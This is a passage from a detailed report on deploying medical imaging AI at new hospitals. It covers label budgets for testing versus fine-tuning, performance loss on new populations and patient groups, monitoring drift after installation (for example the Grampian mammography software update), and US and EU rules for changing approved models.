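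If the model fails the test on the 50 cases, the hospital can use those cases to recalibrate or fine-tune it, but will need new cases to test the result. Testing before adapting also avoids unnecessary changes to a good model.

With 200 labels, the hospital faces a harder trade-off between testing and fine-tuning. Using all 200 for testing would include 100 ill patients, more than the 86 needed to detect a fall to 80%. If the hospital uses 100 for fine-tuning, the test has only 50 ill patients, too few to detect that fall reliably. The larger test is more useful if the supplied model is roughly adequate. If the model has clearly failed, it makes sense to use half the labels for fine-tuning, and the smaller test can still show whether this brought a large improvement.

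These divisions follow from the arithmetic, and little direct evidence supports them. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) say it is an open question how to divide labels between training, choosing a model and testing it.

### Choosing which cases to label

Kay and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed to choose a model by labelling the most informative cases first. If two models agree on 90% of scans, a random sample of 50 contains only about five on which they differ, and labels for the other 45 don't help to choose between them. If a radiologist instead labels 50 scans on which the models disagree, all 50 labels help, about ten times as many as in the random sample.

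Their method, CODA, extends this to any number of models:

1. Combine all the models' predictions into a provisional label for every case, and use it to estimate how often each model confuses one class with another.
2. From these estimates, compute the probability that each model is the most accurate.
3. Find the case whose true label is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the best model most, and ask an expert to label it.
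4. Update the estimates and repeat.

CODA was tested on 26 tasks, mostly involving everyday photographs and text. More than half the time, it found a model within one percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels, and more than 80% of the time it did so with fewer than 100. It beat all earlier methods on 18 of the 26 tasks.

CODA was tested on only one medical task, Camelyon's lymph-node tiles, where it did worse than labelling at random. Over the first 100 labels, the models it chose fell short of the best model's accuracy by about 65% more than those chosen from random labels. CODA's first step uses provisional labels from the models themselves, so it can start from the same kind of shared errors that ruined the Ulm ensemble.

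CODA also selects models by overall accuracy, which is a poor criterion when one class is rare. On one unbalanced language task, it chose a model that gave every sentence the same label. In screening, a model that clears every woman is 99% accurate, so a hospital would need a version that selects for sensitivity and specificity instead. Kay and colleagues list other performance measures as future work.

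Cases chosen this way are also unsuitable for the final test. The models disagree on them, so they tend to be harder than the hospital's usual cases, and a plain average over them would misstate sensitivity and specificity. Weighting each case according to its chance of selection can correct for this, but the estimates stay unstable until the hospital has many labels. A small hospital is better off drawing its test cases at random from its ill patients and from its healthy ones.

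## Performance in patient groups missing from the training data

When a hospital tests a model on its own patients, the average result can hide a group on whom the model fails. Suppose a model finds only 30% of cases in a group that makes up 2% of ill patients, but 90% in everyone else. Its overall sensitivity is 88.8%, which is too close to 90% for a test on a few hundred cases to detect the difference. Published figures for how much accuracy models lose at new hospitals are also averages, so they can hide the same failures.

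### How much accuracy models usually lose

In their 2022 review of 535 studies, Kelly and colleagues could compare a model's performance on internal and external data in only 77. Performance was 6% lower on external data on average. The changes ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and 60 of the 77 studies lost 10% or less. All of these studies date from 2015 to 2019.

Newer reviews disagree about how much performance falls. Musa, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis*, covered 50 studies and report losses of 10 to 25% on unseen populations. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found a median drop in AUC of only about 0.03, but they covered just six studies. They also warn that specificity fell by up to 24 percentage points, a figure from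 a single small study of neck fractures in which specificity dropped from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients while sensitivity stayed the same. Specificity was higher on outside data in two of the other three studies that reported it.

The reviews differ partly because they included different studies. Musa and colleagues looked for research on differences between populations, where large drops in performance are likely. Suleman and colleagues required each study to report both internal and external test results, and excluded 211 of 318 records for lacking an external test.

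Most models are never tested on outside data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found external validation in 40 of 213 studies (18.8%), most of which used a second public dataset. None of the 213 reported a usable figure for how much performance fell under a domain shift. Developers who expect a poor result have little reason to run an outside test or publish it, so the published averages probably understate the usual loss.

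The drop in performance also varies with the disease. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, every model did worse on two outside collections, and AUC fell by 0.12 on average. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, describes three that were tested on outside data. AUC fell by 0.005 for one and rose by 0.012 and 0.067 for the other two. The largest gain may have occurred because lesions turned malignant at a different rate in the new patients.

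### A skin lesion model moved from Vienna to Barcelona

Performance can drop severely for one disease, as a test of a skin lesion model shows. Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, trained a network on 10,015 images from a Vienna collection to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion, then ran it without adaptation on images from Barcelona.

| | Vienna | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
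| Accuracy over all seven kinds | 81.7% | 65.2% |
| Melanomas recognised | 45.2% | 18.6% |

The network was poor at finding melanoma even in the Vienna images, where it missed about 610 of 1,113 melanomas. Its overall accuracy still looked respectable because two-thirds of the images show ordinary moles, and it recognised 95.6% of those. Accuracy on the Vienna images was also slightly inflated because different pictures of the same lesion appeared in both the training and test sets. When the team kept all pictures of a lesion in the same set, accuracy fell to 79.5%.

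The team built the network to test a new activation function, a small mathematical operation inside the network, and not for clinical use. They trained it from scratch to imitate a smaller pretrained network. A fine-tuned ImageNet network did better on images from the same source as the training data (85.0%), but the team did not test it on the Barcelona images. They also give no AUC for Barcelona, so it is unclear whether the network had lost its ability to rank lesions or only needed different thresholds. Domain-adversarial training helped on Barcelona images in the comparison by Chamarthi and colleagues, so unlabelled local images might recover some of the lost performance.

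A model can fail on many patients even when the new hospital looks much like the old one. Vienna and Barcelona, for example, are both European cities with specialist skin clinics.

### Fairness corrections that do not travel

Models also make more mistakes on some groups than on others within a single hospital. Developers can try to correct this during training. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the correction lasts when the model is used elsewhere. They trained 3,456 networks on 357,167 chest X-ray images from Boston, one for each combination of four findings (an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, a collapsed lung, and no finding at all), four patient attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points.

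The main measure was the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom the model misses. For "no finding", a miss means the model labels an ill patient healthy. Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points, with the widest between age groups. For an enlarged heart, the miss rates of patients aged 18 to 40 and 80 to 100 differed by 20 points.

The team froze each network and trained a simple classifier to identify a patient's group from the network's features. Networks whose features revealed more about the group tended to have wider gaps between groups, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task and 0.59 for sex in the collapsed-lung task. As with hospital signatures, this doesn't prove that the networks relied on the information.

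#### Closing the gap in Boston

The corrections work in different ways. One method draws patients from each group equally often. Another, GroupDRO, concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss for group $g$ and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The team also used DANN, with the second classifier trying to identify the patient's group instead of the hospital, and a variant that does this separately for ill and healthy patients.

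On the Boston data, the corrections GroupDRO and DANN closed the gap between age groups in detecting an enlarged heart, with almost no loss of AUC. But in the "no finding" task, networks with narrower gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups. For age, the correlation between the two was −0.85.

Part of this conflict is unavoidable, because when disease rates differ, an imperfect model can't have both equal error rates and scores with the same meaning in every group. Suppose a disease affects 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones, and a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups. Among the patients it flags, 67% of the older ones are ill but only 30% of the younger ones.

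#### Testing the corrected networks elsewhere

The team then ran the Boston networks on five other collections, two from the NIH and one each from Stanford, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. Of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, five had a negative correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere, and three had a weak positive one. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lung when the attribute was age. It was −0.50 for a collapsed lung when the attribute was sex and race combined, so the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

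A new hospital can change the gap by affecting one group more than the other. If $G_S$ is the gap at the source hospital, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in the two groups' error rates, the gap at the target is

$$G_T = G_S + (\Delta_1 - \Delta_2).$$

One network trained at Stanford misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at about the same rate there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap of 3.2 points. No correction at Stanford could have prevented this, because the rates there were already about equal.

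#### Choosing a network that stays fair

A developer who has only home data must still choose one network. Yang and colleagues discarded networks whose AUC was much lower than that of the best ordinary network, then compared eight selection rules on 42 combinations of outside collection, finding and attribute. For each combination, they measured how much wider the gap between patient groups on the outside data was for the network each rule chose than for the fairest available network, which a developer could not have identified in advance.

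Choosing the networks whose features revealed least about the patient's group gave narrower gaps between groups on outside data, on average, than choosing those with the narrowest gaps on data from the training source. Among the training methods, DANN did best. The published p-values, some below $10^{-100}$, greatly exaggerate the certainty of these results because they compare 1,000 resampled averages, although the results come from only 42 overlapping combinations. The evidence on race is weaker still because Stanford's was the only outside collection that recorded it.

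Removing too much group information can also make a model less accurate. The counting argument about hospitals with different disease rates applies to patient groups too. If 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones have a disease, and the features hide age completely, the network must flag the same share of both groups, so its error rates for the two groups add up to at least 15 percentage points. Yang and colleagues add that some attributes affect the disease, as sex does in breast cancer, and that forcing equal error rates can make a model worse for everyone.

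Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% in a patient group missing from the training data requires about 86 ill patients from that group. If the group makes up 5% of ill patients, a hospital would need about 1,700 ill patients to find that many, unless it searched its archive for that group.

### A foundation model compared with radiologists

Foundation models that learn from X-rays and their written reports don't need a disease label for each image, so they might inherit fewer of the labellers' biases. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with CheXzero, one such model for chest X-rays, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*.

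On 666 chest X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero matched or outperformed three radiologists, with AUCs of 0.917 to 0.938 for three findings. But its miss rates differed more between patient groups than the radiologists' did. The comparison by race probably involves very few X-rays, since about 5% of those in the full Stanford collection are of Black patients, and at that rate the test set would contain about 36.

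In the far larger Boston collection, CheXzero wrongly classified women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients as healthy more often than other patients, and the error rate was higher still for combinations such as Black women. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

A shortage of training images can't fully explain the gaps, because women account for 48% of the Boston images. The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, which would happen if the model gave those groups lower disease scores overall and a single threshold was used for everyone. In that case, separate thresholds might narrow the gaps, but the hospital would have to record each patient's group and justify treating the same score differently in different groups.

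The team also tested 48 findings on films from Spain. Miss rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45. The largest gaps were for findings with only 100 to 200 films, so chance may have enlarged them.

A simple classifier could predict a patient's demographic group from CheXzero's features, with an AUC of 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for being aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for being Black. Three radiologists looking at the same X-rays guessed race little better than chance. A doctor checking the model's output therefore can't see the cue that may have influenced it.

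### Darker skin and children

Evidence on skin tone is scarce. The review by Fahad and colleagues describes one comparison of programs that outline skin lesions, in which Dice overlap was 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin. This difference is large, but the accuracy of outlines is weak evidence of how many melanomas a diagnostic model would miss.

The evidence on children is much stronger. According to *Lack of children in public medical imaging data points to growing age bias in biomedical AI*, children make up less than 1% of the patients in public medical imaging data, and chest X-ray models trained on adults increasingly make errors in assessing heart size in young children. One likely reason is that a healthy infant's heart fills a larger share of the chest than an adult's, so these models can misclassify it as enlarged.

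The share of children differs greatly between collections. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (2026), another review, puts it below 1% in the NIH chest X-rays. The age counts in the CheXzero study give 4.8% for the same X-rays, with 5,402 of 112,120 images in the youngest age group (up to 18). By the same counts, the Boston collection has no images in that group and Stanford's has 103.

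*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies in which researchers ran adult-trained programs on children's images without adapting them. All but two reported worse performance. Lung nodule detection programs found 68 to 100% of nodules in adults but 26 to 68% in children. In outlining tasks, Dice overlap fell by more than 0.10 for several organs. Children aged two and under had the worst results.

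Many of the 20 studies used children from a single hospital, and some included the same children as others, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Performance also does not always fall. Jhawar and Wang's adult-trained brain tumour network, for example, did well on children's scans before any adaptation. Laborie and colleagues deliberately tested programs without adaptation, so their figures don't measure how much accuracy fine-tuning on children's images would recover.

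### Former gold miners in Southern Africa

Former gold miners in Southern Africa often have silicosis, tuberculosis or both. The diseases can look alike on an X-ray, and scars from either can hide the other. Few radiologists work in the rural areas many miners returned to, so software that reads the films could help. The diagnosis also affects compensation, because South Africa pays more for silicosis with tuberculosis than for silicosis alone.

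Terespolsky and colleagues argue that imported software is unsuited to this task. They cite a 2020 test in which commercial programs separated diseased lungs from normal ones with AUCs above 0.90. When the films also included silicosis or both diseases, the best AUC for detecting tuberculosis was 0.81. The lowest was about 0.65, according to *Accuracy of Computer-Aided Detection of Occupational Lung Disease* (Ehrlich, Barker and colleagues, 2022).

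That drop reflects more than domain shift. Tuberculosis is harder to tell from silicosis than from a healthy lung, so a model trained entirely on miners would probably score lower on the mixed films too. Age also makes the task harder. Terespolsky and colleagues cite a test in the general South African population in which several programs did significantly worse in people over 55 and in people who had had tuberculosis before. Half the miners in the study by Ehrlich and colleagues were 62 or older.

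#### The argument against transfer learning

From this experience, Terespolsky and colleagues conclude that transfer learning is insufficient and that developers should build complete systems from local data. They argue that good local images are too scarce for effective fine-tuning, that international models were trained on too few patients with both diseases, and that biases from the original training can persist or even grow after fine-tuning.

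The main experiment used about 2,000 X-rays of miners exposed to silica dust, an international tuberculosis X-ray collection and a public model trained on international images. The model converted each X-ray into a set of features. A method called t-SNE, which tries to place images with similar features close together, then mapped the X-rays in two dimensions. The international X-rays formed separate groups with and without tuberculosis, but the miners' X-rays formed a single cluster that mixed those with and without the disease.

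The map shows that the unadapted model represents the miners' films differently, but it doesn't test transfer learning, because nobody fine-tuned the model or compared it with one trained only on local films. The map also compresses many features into two numbers, so it can lose differences that a classifier could use. In pathology, for example, Phikon-v2's features clustered by hospital but still separated tumour from healthy tissue.

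The labels also differ. Most of the miners' tuberculosis was old and inactive, and their labels came from a panel that reads X-rays for compensation claims. Some of the mixing on the map may therefore occur because "tuberculosis" means something different in the two collections.

Two further experiments are relevant, but neither compares adaptation with local training. In one, halving image resolution lowered the accuracy of silicosis detection by up to 5%, while tuberculosis detection stayed the same or improved slightly. Silicosis often appears as fine nodules, which can disappear when an image is shrunk. Many X-ray networks read very small images (those of Yang and colleagues used 224 × 224 pixels), so a developer should choose a starting model that accepts larger ones. In the other experiment, the most accurate of three models (95%) relied on a letter printed in the corner of an example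 film, which is a clear shortcut, but all the films came from an international collection.

#### Evidence that reuse can work

Ehrlich and colleagues had already tested commercial software on 501 X-rays from miners who came forward for screening at three rural sites. Ehrlich and one of these colleagues, Yassi, also co-wrote the 2026 argument against transfer learning. One of the programs was a silicosis detector that its maker had built by transfer learning from a tuberculosis model. None of the 501 X-rays had been in the detector's training data. The researchers compared its results with two expert readings, one by a single specialist and one that two others agreed on.

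| | First expert reading | Second expert reading |
|---|---|---|
| Silicosis, AUC | 0.908 | 0.861 |
| Silicosis, specificity at 90% sensitivity | 77.0% | 63.6% |
| Tuberculosis, specificity at 90% sensitivity | 71.6% | 73.1% |

For tuberculosis screening, the World Health Organization asks for a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 70%. The software met that standard for tuberculosis against both expert readings and would have met it for silicosis against one. The two readings agreed only moderately on who had silicosis, which limits how closely any program could match both.

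These results weaken the claim that adapted models can't work for miners, but they don't settle the hardest case. The study counted a film as silicosis whether or not it also showed tuberculosis, so it did not repeat the test that had lowered the AUC to 0.81. It also doesn't report which films the maker used to train the silicosis detector, and these may have included images from the region.

More diverse training data can also help. *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024) describes a tuberculosis detector trained on films from ten countries and tested on several populations, including South African miners. The detector was no worse than radiologists at finding active tuberculosis. The miners' compensation scheme also needs to recognise old disease, which is a different task.

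### Local development or adaptation

The strongest reason to develop models locally is that the labels a hospital needs may not exist anywhere else. For example, no foreign dataset records which scars a South African compensation panel would attribute to old tuberculosis, and methods that use only unlabelled images cannot supply that information.

Terespolsky and colleagues add an economic reason. Silicosis is common among miners but rare worldwide, so a company would earn little from software that detects it. A public team could build it anyway, publish its failures and let others check the work, whereas vendors often don't disclose known weaknesses. Local control would also keep the benefits and technical skills in the communities that supply the images. They warn that the alternative could be "digital colonialism", in which developers elsewhere profit from the data while local patients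 benefit little.

The main objection is that local data are scarce. For *PaliGemma-CXR* (2025), researchers in Uganda spent more than a year collecting chest X-rays of people with suspected tuberculosis in urban and rural areas. They needed approval from a hospital ethics committee and a national research council, and two trained readers reviewed every image. They ended up with 1,835 images, close to the roughly 2,000 in the miners' collection. They used these images to adapt PaliGemma, a general image-and-text model from Google, instead of training a network from scratch.

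A network trained from scratch on so few images can easily perform worse than an imported one. Xiong and colleagues found that, on Australian brain scans, a network trained on the local scans did about ten points worse than an unadapted one trained on another study's scans. Brain scans from two research studies probably differ less than X-rays of miners and of patients abroad, so the imported model's advantage might be smaller in Southern Africa.

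Labelled local images have also improved imported models. Musa and colleagues describe a model that gained 28% in accuracy on Nigerian chest X-rays through adversarial adaptation with labels, and another that reached an AUC of 0.91 after retraining on Thai films. Across their review, though, gains from adaptation and transfer learning were usually 5 to 15%, often smaller than the losses from moving to a new population. More than half of the studies did not test their models externally.

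The miners' 2,000 films would be enough for a direct comparison. A team could set aside several hundred for testing, keeping all of each miner's films in the same set, and have experts label tuberculosis and silicosis separately. It could then use the remaining films to train one network from scratch, fine-tune an international one, and fit a simple classifier to the frozen features of a third network. Repeating this with 250, 500 and 1,000 training films would show whether the network trained from scratch is catching up with the other two and roughly how many more films it would need. If it needs many more, federated training could let compensation agencies in neighbouring countries contribute their films without sending them abroad.

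Local development can start from an imported network. A public team in Johannesburg could fine-tune one with its own labels, evaluate it on its own test set, and publish the results for each group of miners. This would meet most of Terespolsky and colleagues' demands, but not their demand for a model built entirely on local data. Their experiments don't yet show whether a model built that way would be more accurate.

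## Detecting decline after installation and changing the model lawfully

A local test shows how a model performs with the scanners, software and patients a hospital has at the time. All of these can change within months while the model stays the same. A manufacturer may update the software that sharpens the images, an engineer may adjust the X-ray dose, or the hospital may replace a machine. Family doctors may also start referring people with milder complaints, so that fewer of the patients are ill and a larger share of the model's alarms is false.

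Machines of the same brand can differ in software and dose settings. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 British mammography systems, with settings collected between January 2023 and February 2024. The systems included seven models, each with two to seven versions of its control software in use. Siemens systems used 80 to 150% of the standard dose, and only 32% of them used the default. At one medical physics department with records going back to 2011, two to six software versions were in use across Hologic machines at the same time. Training images lag years behind these changes because confirmed labels take time to arrive.

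### Documented changes in mammography

The clearest case comes from a Scottish screening service, NHS Grampian. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* tested Mia, a commercial AI from Kheiron, on 55,916 past examinations from five X-ray machines of the same model, so the test affected no patients. At the company's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Its AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several makes of machine, including an older Hologic model, but not on this model.

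The company then set a local threshold, but the monthly recall rate still jumped on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. The image headers, which store technical details with each picture, showed that every jump coincided with an update of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8, while Mia had not changed.

| | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly recall rate, AI | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
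| Monthly recall rate, first human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| Sensitivity, first human reader | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| AI threshold set afterwards | 0.2712 | 0.4319 |

A change in the women screened or the season is an unlikely explanation because the dates were staggered. With a separate threshold for each software version, the AI had a recall rate of 13.0% on the test data. It flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, while the first reader flagged 261. This recall rate was still above the British limit of 9% for double reading, and it still differed between machines. Setting the thresholds took 16,204 examinations, plus 35 extra cancers because the updated machines had so few.

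Google's mammography system had similar trouble in 2023, when it read 9,266 examinations at 12 London sites without influencing care. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the developers had set its thresholds on images from 2016. The AI recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer machines may be part of the explanation. In the study's older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the newer Hologic model, which was used in Grampian, and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. However, the human readers' results had also shifted since 2016, so the machines may not explain all of the difference.

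A new version of the AI also changes results, even when it is better on average. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of the commercial product Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. AUC for cancers found at screening rose from 0.949 to 0.976, and the share of these cancers with the highest risk score, 10, rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. But 11 of the 737 cancers dropped below 10, including three that both radiologists had rated as suspicious. Among women whom radiologists had recalled and found healthy, the share with a score of 10 rose from 25.2% to 31.4%. A clinic that sends every examination scored 10 to an extra reader would have to plan for these changes before installing the update.

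Some failures originate outside the model. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it developed itself, which together run over 10,000 times a week. One algorithm, which traces nerve fibres in the brain, stopped running because someone had renamed an MRI series and the routing software no longer recognised that series. Another stopped after a change to the clinic's computer systems. When a program that outlines arteries failed, specialists had to outline them by hand, and the typical turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

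### Monitoring without labels

In much of radiology, monitoring still depends on user complaints, occasional audits and incident reports, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. A more systematic approach compares recent scans with a reference set, such as the scans used to validate the model. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) separates changes in the data from changes in performance, which generally take labels to measure. A hospital can follow the data in four steps:

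1. Count how often the model runs and how often it fails. Weekly counts of zero exposed both routing faults at Mayo.
2. Read the image headers for scanner model, software version, dose and patient age. An alert for any new value would have caught the Grampian updates on the first day.
3. Turn each scan into features with a fixed network and compare them with the features of the reference scans.
4. Compare the model's scores, and the share of patients it flags, with those on the reference scans.

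The usual tool for monitoring a rate, such as the share of women recalled, is a control chart, which raises an alarm when the rate moves more than three standard deviations from its normal value. If a machine examines 300 women a month and the AI normally recalls 11%, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.11 \times 0.89/300}$, or 1.8 percentage points, and the upper limit is 16.4%. The lowest monthly recall rate after the Grampian update was 23.8%, so this chart would have raised the alarm in the first month.

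For whole sets of scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the reference scores and the new ones:

$$D = \max_p \left|F_{\text{ref}}(p) - F_{\text{new}}(p)\right|.$$

If the scores of $n$ reference scans and $m$ new ones follow the same distribution, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$ only 5% of the time. For 2,000 reference scans and 500 new ones, this limit is 0.068. If 90% of reference scores but only 62% of new scores lie below 0.40, the gap is at least 0.28, so the program raises an alarm.

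Features are lists of numbers, so they need a different test. The program computes the distance between the features of the old and new scans, usually the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It then shuffles the scans between "old" and "new" many times, recomputing the distance each time, and reports a change if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one.

#### What an alarm means

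An alarm shows that the data have probably changed, but it doesn't show that patients are worse off. With 100,000 scans in each set, the limit for $D$ falls to 0.006, so the test detects differences too small to matter to any patient. Alarms also occur by chance. A hospital that runs one test a week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year, and has a 93% chance of at least one.

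A real change can also have little effect on the model's output. When Roschewitz and colleagues varied the share of women in sets of chest X-rays, a test on features from a suitable network detected the change 85% of the time with 250 images, while a test on the pneumonia model's scores detected it less than 5% of the time. For these reasons, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* recommends re-evaluating a model after an alarm and retraining it only if its performance has fallen.

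The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a model still works. Suppose nine of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, the model flags 130 of the 1,000, and a new machine blurs small tumours so that sensitivity halves from 90% to 45%. The model then flags about four fewer women per 1,000, but that number already varies by about 11 either way by chance. The hospital needs confirmed cancers to detect such a loss, and the 9,266 London examinations included only 73.

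When no radiologist sees the images that the AI clears, even the usual audits no longer happen. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared films, because staff report too few device faults for incident reports to be enough. If they re-read 300 films and find no missed disease, the AI could still be missing it in up to 1% of the films it clears.

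*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation after installation. All four moved away from their validated performance. Calibration drifted first, often before any detectable change in how well the systems ranked patients. Missing inputs and delayed data gave warning before confirmed outcomes were available. The systems are anonymous and only some use images, so the study is better evidence for what to monitor than for how often imaging models decline.

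### Identifying the kind of shift

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. In their 2024 study, Roschewitz and colleagues devised a method that uses unlabelled scans to separate prevalence shift, covariate shift (here, any change in the images from a new scanner or a different mix of patients) and a mixture of the two. It works in five steps:

1. Test the scores and the features against a reference set, with a stricter limit to allow for running several tests. If neither differs, stop.
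2. Estimate the new disease rate from the model's scores.
3. Resample the reference set so that it has this disease rate.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, report a prevalence shift.
5. If it remains, the images have changed. Compare the scores again. If they differed at first and now agree, report a mixed shift, and otherwise a covariate shift alone.

The first step needs both a test on scores and a test on features, because each often misses changes that the other detects. With 250 mammography examinations, the score test found only 25% of scanner changes, while tests on features from any trained network found at least 80%. The score test was much better at finding changes in prevalence. The best features came from networks trained without labels, and one trained only on everyday photographs worked well enough that a hospital would not have to train its own.

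The researchers simulated shifts in public collections of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, 200 times for each setting.

| Shift | New images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or site | 500 (mammography: 250 examinations) | 89% |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 85% |

Some results were weaker than these averages, such as 77% for a change in both scanner and prevalence in a Spanish chest X-ray collection. When nothing had changed, the tests raised an alarm about 5% of the time, as designed, and somewhat more often in mammography.

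The method cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, although the image headers often show which it is. A new scanner can also distort the disease rate estimated in step 2. Resampling the reference set to that wrong rate could make the scores agree, and the program would then report a mixed shift even though the disease rate had not changed.

The simulations were also easier than practice because the researchers changed prevalence by resampling, so the disease always looked the same. The mammography task was to grade breast density in four classes, not to find cancer. Where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, even doubling the rate changes the scores of only a few women in a thousand, so the method would probably miss the increase.

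The method should classify a change like the one in Grampian as a covariate shift. Prediction alignment, which maps the new scores onto the old distribution, would then be a reasonable correction. After a mixed shift, the hospital cannot make a safe correction without labels.

### Rules for changing an approved model

In the United States, a manufacturer that changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 2022 law, it can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release any change that follows the plan without a new submission.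 A plan can allow different changes at different hospitals, but the product must keep its intended use.

A plan for a mammography product might let the manufacturer reset the threshold after each X-ray software update. It could require that the share of women flagged return to within one percentage point of the reference, and that the model still find at least 85% of a set of confirmed cancers. Those cancers would have to come from machines with the new software, and such cases were scarce even in Grampian's data.

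*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that keeps the records such a plan requires. Each model has a versioned label listing its intended use, known failures, performance by patient group and date of last revalidation. Doctors cannot see a model's results until its label exists.

Since 2021, the European Union's Medical Device Regulation has required most diagnostic software to have a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. Manufacturers must also have substantial changes assessed. The EU's AI Act adds duties on training data, documentation, logging and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need assessment by a notified body.

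An amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed these duties and entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports. For AI in medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS, instead of the original date of 2 August 2027 listed by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the date is 2 December 2027.

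From 2028, the AI Act will require a new assessment for a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes the manufacturer specified at the first assessment will not count as substantial, which resembles the American plan. Products already on the market by then will be subject to these duties only if their design later changes significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason not to update an old model, even when it needs it.

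Critics disagree about how much the amendment achieved. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, lists the removal of double regulation among the main points of the deal behind it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only gained time. The device rules may also change. The European Parliament's health committee has largely backed the Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform them, with some additions, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

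### Who is responsible after a change

Under the EU device rules, anyone who modifies a product in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. This would generally include a hospital that fine-tunes a model it bought. From 2028, the AI Act will treat anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system in much the same way. The new EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control as its manufacturer.

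| What changes | Who is mainly responsible in the EU |
|---|---|
| The hospital adjusts the threshold within the manufacturer's instructions | The manufacturer for the model, the hospital for following the instructions |
| The manufacturer retrains the model on the hospital's images | The manufacturer |
| The hospital fine-tunes the model itself | The hospital |
| Another company updates the X-ray machine | No single party |

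EU law lets hospitals make devices for their own patients without a notified body. The hospital needs a quality management system, may not pass the device to another organisation, and must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A locally fine-tuned model might qualify, but the paperwork would be heavy for a small hospital. In the United States, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or intended use counts as a remanufacturer, though it is less clear how far this applies to a hospital that changes software only for its own use.

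The Grampian case belongs in the last row of the table because nobody had changed the AI. Mackenzie and colleagues assign responsibility for such changes jointly to AI suppliers, makers of mammography machines, screening units and medical physics services. In practice, somebody has to tell the hospital's AI team before an engineer installs an update.

### What buyers can learn about earlier testing

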